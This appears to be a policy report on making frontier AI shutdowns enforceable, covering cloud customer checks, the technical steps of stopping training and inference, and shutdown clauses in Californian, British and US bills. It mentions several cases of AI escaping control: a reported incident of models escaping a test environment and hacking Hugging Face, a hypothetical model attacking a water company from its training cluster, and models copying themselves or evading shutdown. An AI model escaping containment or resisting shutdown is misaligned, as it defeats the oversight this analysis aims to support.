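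Egan and Heim consider this more flexible than export controls on chips, because a provider can suspend cloud access at any time. They admit that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even from the provider. Antitrust law may also limit what competing cloud companies can tell one another about their customers.

The history of banking suggests that reporting rules need enforcement to work. For more than a decade after the US Bank Secrecy Act took effect, regulators did not enforce its reporting rules and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers then became more evasive, and criminals still use shell companies to hide who they are.

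A provider that has checked its customers also knows whom to contact in a shutdown and which accounts belong together. Egan and Heim's suggested list of company details and owners would cover most of this information. It does not include an emergency contact who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to stop a job, but this would be easy to add.

The United States came close to adopting part of the idea. Executive Order 14110 called for checks on foreign cloud customers, and in January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce published its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). The rule would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and their owners before opening an account, and to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers would have had to do the same. It also provided for reports on the training of large AI models.

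The rule would have exempted accounts whose customers and owners were all American, so it would have given the government little information about the leading US developers. It would have required providers to decide in advance when to close an account, but the ground for closure was failure to establish who the customer was, regardless of how dangerous the model was.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed only part of the proposed rule's legal basis, because the rule also rested on an older order about foreign cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025 and does not appear to have taken effect since.

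The government has instead returned to cloud access through export controls. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, says the rule aims to stop such companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting machines in third countries.

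The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a job between sites. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future chips. A separate 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China only if the recipient runs "rigorous" checks to keep out unauthorised remote users.

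The new rule controls who may rent computing power, so data-centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who their customers' parent companies are. But a provider could comply fully without ever testing whether it could stop a large job.

### Carrying out a shutdown order

Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can cut off an account, but do not specify a procedure. On a large cluster, this would probably involve finding the machines, disabling automatic restart, cancelling the jobs, revoking credentials, isolating the network, preserving weights and logs, cutting the power if necessary, and confirming the result. The best order depends on the danger, since some of these steps alert the customer to the shutdown.

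The provider first matches the order to an account and the account to its machines. Billing records make this simple if the order names a company. If it names only a model, the provider may not know which of the customer's jobs is running it, and has to ask the developer or stop everything the customer runs. A reluctant developer might not answer, and a complete stop could interrupt safety tests. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove which model a machine is running without revealing the weights. For now, a shared register of large runs would be more practical, provided it listed the machines assigned to each. Even with a good match, the provider misses accounts that the customer holds through a reseller or under another name.

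The provider has to disable automatic restart before cancelling anything. Large training runs fail so often that developers have automated the recovery. *MoFa* (2025), a study of the performance of large training runs, describes the usual routine, in which the system detects a failed job, isolates the fault and resumes from the latest checkpoint. That software may treat a job killed from outside as a crash, so if an engineer only ended the processes, the run could resume within minutes.

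With restart disabled, the provider can cancel the job, ideally after letting it save a final checkpoint so that no work is lost. This requires control of the software that schedules jobs, which the provider lacks on "bare-metal" rentals, where the customer gets whole machines and runs all the software on them. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider still controls the network in that case. It can also cut the power, but these methods are cruder than cancelling the job.

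Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords, keys and access tokens that people and programs use to reach the account. This prevents anyone from starting a new job, but it does not end jobs already running, and some tokens keep working until they expire. Accounts with other cloud companies are unaffected.

A provider can halt a training run by cutting the network links between servers, even without access to the customer's software. The chips have to exchange results about once a second, so the run stalls almost at once. Running a copy of a finished model, known as inference, takes far fewer machines. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for policing AI data centres, gives the example of a model with 6 trillion parameters, which fits into a single rack of 72 chips. Such a copy would keep running even if the provider cut every link between racks.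 To stop it from answering users or acting on the internet, the provider would also have to cut the rack's connection to the outside.

The outside connection also matters because the customer, or a thief, could use it to copy the weights. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up 810 gigabytes. Copying them out over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take just over a minute. A full checkpoint, at about 16 bytes per parameter, would take less than nine minutes. If anyone might try to move the model, the provider should cut the outside connection before it cancels the job or notifies the customer.

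The provider then has to preserve the weights, the checkpoints and the logs. Investigators will need them to find out what went wrong, and the developer will need them to restart if the authority allows it. The provider should freeze the account instead of closing it, because closing it may trigger automatic deletion. If the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider can keep the files but cannot read them. Someone also has to guard the files, since a frozen copy of a dangerous model is as attractive to thieves as a running one.

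Cutting the power is the last resort if the software controls fail or nobody trusts them. It works on any program, but it wipes working memory and stops every other customer on the same supply. Kimpson and colleagues assume that each chip, with its share of overheads, uses up to 1.1 kilowatts, so 16,000 chips would use up to about 18 megawatts. A provider would want to remove a load of that size in stages and warn the grid operator, unless the danger was immediate. Chips that need regular cryptographic permission to run would offer another way to stop a model, but today's data centres do not depend on them.

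Finally, somebody has to confirm that the model has stopped. The provider's monitoring will show idle machines, but a regulator may not want to rely on it, particularly if the provider is also the developer. An independent power meter would be a good check on a complete shutdown, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. It would be less conclusive if the order stopped training but allowed inference. The regulator would then need a detector like the one from Kimpson and colleagues, and perhaps a full day of readings.

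All of this confirms only that the model has stopped at one site. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes training as very hard to move and inference as fairly easy to replicate. A developer that loses its training cluster would have to find another large one, which could take weeks or months. But a popular model may already be running in several regions, and the developer's software may send users to another region as soon as one shuts down. An order to stop inference therefore has to reach every region and every provider at about the same time.

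### What the Llama 3 run lost each time it stopped

Records of past training runs suggest that an emergency stop would not wreck a run worth many millions of dollars, though companies might object that it would. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78 per cent of them. Automated recovery still kept the run doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time.

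Suppose a shutdown order had stopped that run half an hour after its last checkpoint. The lost work would have been

16,384 chips × 0.5 hours = 8,192 chip-hours,

or about 0.04 per cent of the 54 days. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $25,000.

Half an hour per interruption is probably too pessimistic. If the run did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time, the interruptions took up less than 130 of its 1,296 hours, or under 19 minutes each, including restart time.

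Restarting a training run takes longer on larger clusters. *FFTrainer* (2025), which describes a system for faster recovery, reports that the chips must re-establish their communication groups before they can load the checkpoint, and that this step alone can take 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) on 2,048 chips. A provider that stopped a run by mistake should therefore not expect it to resume as soon as the order is lifted.

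Larger runs should break down more often. If each chip failed as often as Llama 3's did, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour. *FFTrainer* gives a lower rate, but counts only chip failures. It estimates a 91 per cent chance of a breakdown every three hours on tens of thousands of chips. Companies have published little about runs bigger than Meta's. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* mentions two systems from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but both are smaller. One, on over 10,000 chips, recovered from more than 100 failures in several weeks. The other, on 9,600 chips, recorded 38,236 explicit failures in three months and still spent 97 per cent of its time on useful training.

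Developers of large models already save their work often and can resume after losing machines without warning, so they have built most of what a safe stop needs. A provider could practise a shutdown with little added disruption by waiting for the next breakdown, keeping the job stopped for a few extra minutes and checking that it does not restart by itself.

The main cost of stopping a training run is the time it stays stopped. At the same assumed price, each idle day for a cluster the size of Meta's would waste about $1.2 million, 48 times the value of the lost half hour. The provider could reduce that waste by renting the machines to someone else, but the developer might then have to wait to get them back. During a long stop, the developer could also lose its lead over competitors, which no checkpoint can restore. A regulator that wants to limit these losses should focus more on investigating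 and deciding quickly than on the moment of the stop.

### Stopping a model that people are using

Stopping inference costs more than stopping training, because other people depend on it. If a model earned $10 billion a year, each hour offline would cost its developer about $1.1 million in sales, around 45 times the cost of losing half an hour of work on the Llama 3 training run. Customers would probably lose more, since they presumably pay for the model because it is worth more to them than its price. Software that relies on the model would fail, and automated tasks would stop halfway through. Customers could resend their questions later, but a business or hospital would still have had to manage without answers in the meantime.

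Some customers could switch to another developer's model if they had prepared for it. That would reduce the disruption from stopping one model. It would help much less if an authority stopped several at once, and the substitute might be less safe than the original.

An authority could therefore reasonably stop a training run on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a model in wide use. A false alarm that held up training for an hour would cost tens of thousands of dollars on a cluster of Llama 3's size, while the same mistake with a popular model could cost the public many millions. But the danger may be more urgent with a model in use, because it is already acting in the world, and a high standard of proof could delay a shutdown when it is most needed.

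Milder measures would help with this. Heim and colleagues mention slowing a customer's access, reducing its computing power or limiting certain jobs until the authorities have investigated them. A developer could also block the most dangerous uses or move its customers back to an older version of the model. These measures would work poorly if the model were copying itself to other machines, but many emergencies will probably be less severe.

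Lucid Computing proposes a way to prevent large training runs without switching off the models people already use. A data centre would divide its machines into groups just big enough to run an existing model, and equipment agreed on by all parties would limit the traffic in and out of each group. This would hinder training across many groups, which needs a great deal of bandwidth, but not questions and answers, which need very little. A random router would also make it hard for groups to send data to each other. Lucid Computing estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long.

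That estimate came from an analysis by Claude, Anthropic's AI, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. The system would offer much less protection against training smaller models. Developers would have to move web searches and other tools off the machines that run the model, and operators would have to rearrange their data centres long before any order arrived.

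## Bills that put the duty on data centres in California and Britain

Cloud companies can usually cut off a customer, but lawmakers have rarely tried to require them to be ready to do so in an AI emergency. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2026, members of both Houses of the British Parliament tried to add a shutdown power to a cyber security bill. The Californian bill would have required operators to be ready to cut off a customer, but it gave no official a specific power to order it. The British clause would give a minister that power and require operators to prepare for such an order.

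### Clusters and customers in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied mainly to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, these were models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million, and certain large modifications of them. One section applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster". The enrolled bill, the final text that went to the governor, defined a cluster as a set of machines suitable for training AI, with data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

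These figures match the threshold for reporting clusters in Executive Order 14110. The order covered only machines in a single data centre, but California's bill left out that condition, so two neighbouring halls with fast enough links could have counted as one cluster. The threshold is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Because the bill referred to the theoretical maximum, operators might have had to use the faster 8-bit speed, which would have lowered the threshold to about 50,000. Very few companies had a cluster of either size in 2024. ControlAI's compute licence, by comparison, would start at 100 chips.

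The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to repeat these checks each time the customer sought that much computing power again. It also had to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the machines, and keep records of its checks for seven years in case the state's attorney general asked for them.

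"Enough to train a covered model" is harder to apply than it looks, because the bill gave no period. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s, a tenth of a threshold cluster, would reach 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days,

at full speed, and in 289 days at 40 per cent. An operator could reasonably have argued that a three-month rental was too small and a one-year rental was not. A customer who split the run between two companies might have stayed under the line at both, since the bill did not have operators pool their records.

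The cost condition would also have weakened over time. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million H100-hours, which cost $208 million at $3 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.44 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the model would no longer be covered.

Finally, the operator had to be able to "promptly" shut down any resources that such a customer was using to train or run models. This duty was broader than the customer checks because it covered inference and every model the customer had on those machines, whatever its size. It also matched what providers can do, since they did not have to separate one model from the rest of a customer's work.

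The bill did not define "promptly", require drills or set conditions for restarting. It also did not name an official who could order a shutdown. The attorney general could have sued an operator that had not prepared, or asked a court for an injunction, but a court hearing is a slow way to stop a model in an emergency. In practice the operator would probably have acted at a developer's request or on its own judgement, and it would have had conflicts of interest in deciding whether to shut down a large customer.

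The penalties gave operators little reason to spend much on preparing. An operator that broke these rules faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The $50,000 maximum is 0.05 per cent of the cost of the cheapest training run the bill covered.

### The developer's own switch

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and they had to have this ability before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy and derivative of the model under the developer's control. The developer's written safety protocol had to describe when it would do this, and the developer had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The cluster section did not require operators to consider this risk, though an operator that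 cuts off a whole customer is more likely to cause such disruption.

For a model on rented machines, the developer's and the cloud company's shutdown duties would have overlapped, so one company could have acted if the other refused or was unable to. But the bill did not coordinate them. For example, it had no rule for who should go first or who had to keep the evidence if the developer was trying to save a final checkpoint while the cloud company was cutting the network.

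The cluster section hardly mattered for a company that trained on its own machines, because the section's duties depended on having a customer. Google, as a developer, would have had to be able to stop its own models, but no separate compute provider would have had the same duty.

### The objections and the veto

The shutdown duty drew some of the strongest criticism. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that a mandatory kill switch would discourage programmers from building on open models, for fear of losing software they depended on. By then Wiener had narrowed the duty to models that the developer controlled, so a company would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded. This change answered most of Li's objection, but it also meant that a dangerous open model could keep running after a "full shutdown". The cluster section would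 have helped a little, since it applied to a large customer's models no matter who had made them.

Business groups objected that the cluster section would make cloud companies collect personal details and guess what customers intended, and they warned that customers would take their business elsewhere. The privacy concern seems modest for customers spending tens of millions of dollars, whom a cloud company would want to identify anyway, and the bill let operators accept a corporate contact in place of a named person. The worry about guessing intentions is stronger, because an operator can measure chip-hours but would have had to take the customer's word for much of the rest.

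AI companies disagreed about the bill as a whole. OpenAI opposed it and argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to regulating models by size and cost, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. In his veto message, he mentioned the companies that supply computing power only when summarising the bill, and gave no separate reason for rejecting their duties.

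The argument about small models also applies to the cluster section, but less strongly. A cloud operator needs a size threshold to know which customers to prepare for, and under the section, once a customer had crossed it, the operator had to be able to stop that customer's small models too. The argument about high-risk settings is hard to turn into a duty for operators, who often cannot tell whether a customer's model is writing advertisements or controlling a power station.

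### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on regulating frontier AI. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations and a cost of over $100 million | 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for companies with revenue over $500 million |
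| Cluster operators | Customer checks, records and the ability to shut a customer down | No duties |
| Developer's shutdown | The ability to carry out a full shutdown, before training starts | No duty |
| Safety plan | Required, with the conditions for a full shutdown | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
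| Maximum penalty for developers | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 per cent for repeat violations, where the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised but attached lighter duties to it. A large developer must publish how it would respond to a serious safety incident, and may decide whether that response includes a shutdown. If it loses control of a model and somebody is hurt, it must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 does not give the office power to order the developer or its cloud company to stop the model.

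### A British minister's last resort

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. It updates the 2018 rules that protect the computer systems of essential services such as energy, health and drinking water, and extends them to data centres. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill against superintelligence, proposed an addition, new clause 12, which he worked on with ControlAI. By early June 2026, eleven other MPs had sponsored the clause: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

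*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), a clause put before the Commons, would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre". It would not require those regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could let the clause become law and never write them.

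The minister could use the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency". This would require reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of a computer system covered by the bill, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

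This test is easy to satisfy in some ways, because the minister would not need proof and AI would not have to be the main cause. The clause also covers "non-autonomous means", so it would apply if hackers used an ordinary chatbot to help break into the electricity grid. The minister could then order that chatbot to be shut down for everybody, including the engineers using it to repair the damage. The clause does not expressly require a shutdown to be necessary or proportionate, although a court reviewing the order would probably consider both.

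In other ways the trigger is narrow. A compromise must already have happened, so the minister could not act if tests showed that a model could attack the grid but it had not yet done so. The emergency must also involve a computer system that the bill protects. A model could cause severe harm to human life without compromising such a system, for example by giving a terrorist group working instructions for a biological weapon, and the clause would not cover that.

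### What operators would have to prepare

If the government wrote the regulations, they would have to place the four duties listed in the clause on anyone operating a data centre used to train, deploy or run AI.

Operators would need the technical equipment to carry out an order. The clause leaves the details to the regulations, which could require anything from a tested procedure using the building's circuit breakers to software that ends particular jobs. How useful the minister's power is depends largely on this choice. An operator who leases space to cloud companies may control only the electricity and the cooling, and so could shut down a single AI system only by switching off everything else in the hall too.

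They would also need secure channels for communicating with the minister, partly so that someone at the data centre responds quickly to a valid order. These channels would also protect against forgery, since anyone who could imitate the minister could send a false order to shut down a competitor's or a hospital's computers.

Regular exercises would test whether operators could receive an order safely and carry it out. The clause does not specify how often these would happen or whether the machines would have to stop. The five-minute shutdown every six months that ControlAI suggests would test far more than an exercise limited to a telephone call and a checklist, but it would also cost customers much more.

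Finally, before restarting, an operator would have to complete a review, report on the incident and take measures to prevent a repeat. This is more than SB 1047 offered, but the clause does not specify who decides whether the measures are good enough, or how quickly. If the fault lies in a tenant's model, the operator may also be unable to fix it. Because the review applies to the whole data centre, tenants with no connection to the emergency might have to wait for an AI developer to retrain its model.

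The clause also gives no deadline for obeying the order. The regulations could set one, allowing more time to power down a whole site than to cut a network connection.

The clause comes closest to a compute licence in a less noticed part, which would require the minister to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to help operators comply. A local council might, for example, make a tested shutdown system a condition of planning permission for a new data centre. Operators would then have to plan for a shutdown before building, which is likely to be cheaper than rewiring a finished hall.

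### The offence and the right to go to court

Failing to comply with the operator duties would be a criminal offence, though Sobel's text sets no penalty. It is less clear whether refusing the shutdown order itself would be an offence, because the order comes from one part of the clause and the offence is tied to regulations made under another. The regulations could settle this by making compliance with the order one of the operator's duties. They would need to, because an operator with working equipment might still refuse to use it.

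If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing such an offence, or was about to, the regulations could allow officials to close the premises, turn off the systems or take other action to control the risk. The clause would therefore give the government both kinds of control discussed in ControlAI's plan, a power to give orders and, in reserve, a power to act directly. Officials would still need people who knew how to switch off a large data centre without damaging it.

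After using these reserve powers, the minister would have to give the operator written notice with reasons and tell it of its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add others, or order compensation.

But the clause attaches this right to compensation only to the reserve powers. An operator that refused to comply could apply for compensation after officials switched off its systems by force, while one that obeyed the minister's first order at once would have to rely on judicial review, in which courts rarely award damages. This gives operators an incentive to refuse. Extending the right to every shutdown order would correct that, and the cloud customers who lose most from a mistaken shutdown should probably have a claim as well.

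Parliament would check the minister mainly through reports and debates. Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have to lay a report before Parliament explaining the reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House. The clause does not make the order lapse if Parliament disapproves. Every six months, the minister would also have to report on what might cause an AI emergency, including attacks by hostile states, AI systems capable of autonomous cyber-attacks, and AI that could escape human oversight.

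That last item explains ControlAI's statement that the amendment "defines superintelligence" and could be the first law to do so. But the text calls for the minister to report on AI that could threaten national security by itself and escape human control, and mentions "superintelligent AI" only as a name people give to some of these systems. No power or offence in the clause depends on whether a system is superintelligent.

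### Would it cover a model still in training?

Suppose a developer is training a new model in a British data centre, and nobody outside the company can use it. During a test, the model breaks out of its restricted environment and starts attacking a water company's computers.

Under Sobel's clause, the minister would first have to show that an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had contributed to the attack. The clause defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of individuals in the United Kingdom, or to those who provide and operate essential services. The new model is available to neither group, so the attack would not count as an AI emergency, and the minister could not shut down the model or the building, however serious the danger.

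A minister might argue that the developer's own staff were a "substantial number of individuals". That could work for a company with thousands of British employees using the model, but hardly for a small team running a test. This result fits poorly with the operator duties, which expressly include data centres used for training. An operator would have to buy the equipment and hold the exercises, but the minister would then have no power to use them against the model in training. If a different, publicly available model in the same building had caused an emergency, the minister could stop the training run by ordering the whole building to shut down.

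Two peers, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the crossbencher Baroness Kidron, proposed a partial fix. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the trigger to any AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not the public can use it. A model that attacked a water company from inside its training cluster would seem to meet that test. But the power to stop a single AI system still applies only to systems "deployed on a substantial scale". To stop a model in training, the minister would have to shut down the entire data centre, cutting off any other customers there. A small amendment letting the minister stop individual models in training would have a large practical benefit.

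Neither version would let the minister stop a training run on the basis of what the finished model might do. A licensing authority could suspend the run on that basis, which is one reason an emergency power is a poor substitute for a training licence.

The British bill regulates most data centres with room for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, but the threshold is ten megawatts for those a company runs solely for itself. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saying in February that capacity is a proxy for how essential a data centre is, and that smaller ones may be regulated as critical suppliers.

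At 1.1 kilowatts per chip, one megawatt supports about 900 H100s and ten megawatts about 9,000. A developer with its own data centre just below ten megawatts could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 11 months at 40 per cent of full speed. Sobel's clause uses the bill's definition of a data centre, but it is unclear whether it also uses these thresholds. If it does, a British facility could train a model large enough to meet the compute threshold in either Californian bill without having to prepare for a shutdown. Kidron proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, extend the rules to any data centre whose failure would seriously affect society, but this would depend on the data centre's customers and its links to essential services, so a training cluster with one customer might not qualify.

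### From the Commons to the Lords

Sobel made his case to the Commons twice in June. On 2 June he argued that Britain "is not truly sovereign" while it is helpless in an AI emergency, because the government cannot shut down the country's data centres if an AI attacks them or takes them over (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He called the shutdown switch a last resort.

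The Commons debated his clause with many other amendments on 16 June. In the Hansard text reproduced as Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argued that the government can regulate data centres if they are in Britain, and noted that Greater London is Europe's largest market for them. Much of the debate was about dependence on foreign technology. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market. She also pointed to the American government's recent decision to withdraw foreigners' access to an Anthropic model.

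That concern both supports and weakens the case for a British kill switch. The minister could order an American company's data centre in Slough to shut down, but the same model might keep answering British users from Virginia or Ireland. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign suppliers. When a model is hosted abroad, an order to block British users' access or disconnect essential services from it would often achieve more than an order to a British data centre.

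The Commons voted on three amendments that day. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs rejected a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 votes to 77 and also voted on a register of hostile foreign powers. The bill passed its final Commons stage the same day and went to the Lords without Sobel's clause.

At the bill's second reading on 14 July, several peers complained that it had an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Clement-Jones and Kidron proposed their version of the last-resort clause to address part of this gap.

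Besides widening the trigger, they added duties for "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. Providers would need the same equipment, channels, exercises and restart reviews as data-centre operators. This is a considerable improvement, because a provider can often withdraw one model, while an operator can only switch off the whole data hall. The duties might also apply to foreign companies that serve British users, though it would be difficult to enforce a British order against a company with no staff or machines in Britain. A cloud company that rented space in someone else's data centre, and rented out machines without deploying AI itself, could still meet neither definition.

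Their version also sets penalties of up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both for breaking the operator or provider duties. The extra paragraph on penalties seems to have caused a drafting mistake. It moved the later paragraphs down by one, but some cross-references kept the old numbers, so the duty to notify the company now refers to the penalties instead of the reserve powers. Read literally, the right to go to the High Court no longer covers the action it was meant to challenge. Parliament's lawyers could easily correct this, but would have to do so before anyone relied on the text.

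Kidron proposed something much closer to a licence in a separate clause on "red lines". Makers of certain AI products would need approval from the AI Security Institute before offering them in Britain. They would have to show that a product could not, among other things, evade human oversight or shutdown, copy itself autonomously in a dangerous way, or help develop chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can reliably prove that a large model lacks such abilities, so a strict reading could keep every frontier model off the market. A lower standard, such as convincing evidence that the safeguards work, would be more practical. Approval would also come at release, after training had finished, so it would not address a model that escaped during a test.

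The Lords considered the bill in Grand Committee, where members cannot vote and a single objection blocks an amendment. The committee sat on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and its next list of amendments began well after the point in the bill where the last-resort clause would have gone. The clause's supporters could propose it again at a later stage, when the whole House can vote.

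### What the government offered instead

The government wanted other powers, which Baroness Lloyd of Effra proposed for the committee's September sittings in amendments on "vendor-related directions". UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes these amendments, which would let a minister order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product if it created a risk to national security. The supplier could be anywhere in the world.

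These directions could partly serve as a kill switch. If an electricity company relied on a dangerous AI model, the minister could order it to disconnect the model without asking the developer, but the model would keep running for everyone else. The minister would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier first, and allow a reasonable period for each step, though national security can override the consultation. Every direction must also be necessary and proportionate, which makes the safeguards better in one respect than those in Sobel's clause.

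The bill already contained a more general power to direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. A minister could perhaps use this power to order a data centre to switch off certain machines. But it does not require data centres to prepare for such an order, so the minister might not find out how long a shutdown would take until an emergency.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that AI agents might cause serious incidents by acting beyond their instructions. He said the government was developing plans to respond to such incidents and considering how the bill could better protect against AI cyber-attacks and loss of control. His examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI risks across several organisations, and learning from incidents. He did not include a power to shut down models or data centres. He also wanted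 the government to be able to "contain the risks" when an agent causes harm, but it is hard to see how it could do that if the developer refused to act and no official had the authority to stop the machines.

A week later, on 19 October, the government put forward an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more critical and reads the new clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both descriptions concern finding out what went wrong, and neither includes an order to stop.

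Powers of inspection would still make a later shutdown duty more effective, because an official who had examined a company's systems would have a better idea of which machines to stop and whether the company could stop them. In late October the bill was still before the Lords, and the Commons would have to agree to any Lords amendments before it could become law.

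## Two bills in Congress that put the duty on developers

On 23 July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the federal government halt a frontier model. Unlike the British proposals, both put the responsibility mainly on developers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Neither bill appears to have passed the House.

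Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Politico reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites this breach as a reason for the Kill Switch Act in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It also cites the June order against Anthropic, saying the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to issue it. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June.

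### Who the Kill Switch Act would cover

The Kill Switch Act has two tests of size. Developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at the going price of cloud computing in the United States. The company, together with its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. At $3 per H100-hour and 40 per cent of full speed, $100 million buys

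33.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is about half the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶.

Like the cost condition in SB 1047, this test would weaken as computing got cheaper. The bill refers to the "prevailing market price" without specifying a date, so a model that cost $150 million to train might no longer be covered a few years later, even if millions of people still used it. The Secretary could correct this, because the bill would have the department update its main definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

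A company has duties only if it runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that spent years training a powerful model without selling anything would have no duties. It is less clear whether the duties cover the unreleased models of a company that already qualifies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties. But the bill's definition of "covered technology" depends only on computing cost, so OpenAI, for example, would probably have to be able to shut down its internal models too.

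### From throttling to shutdown

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The bill does not mention ending a training run or powering down a facility. It also does not require drills, although the department's rules could add them.

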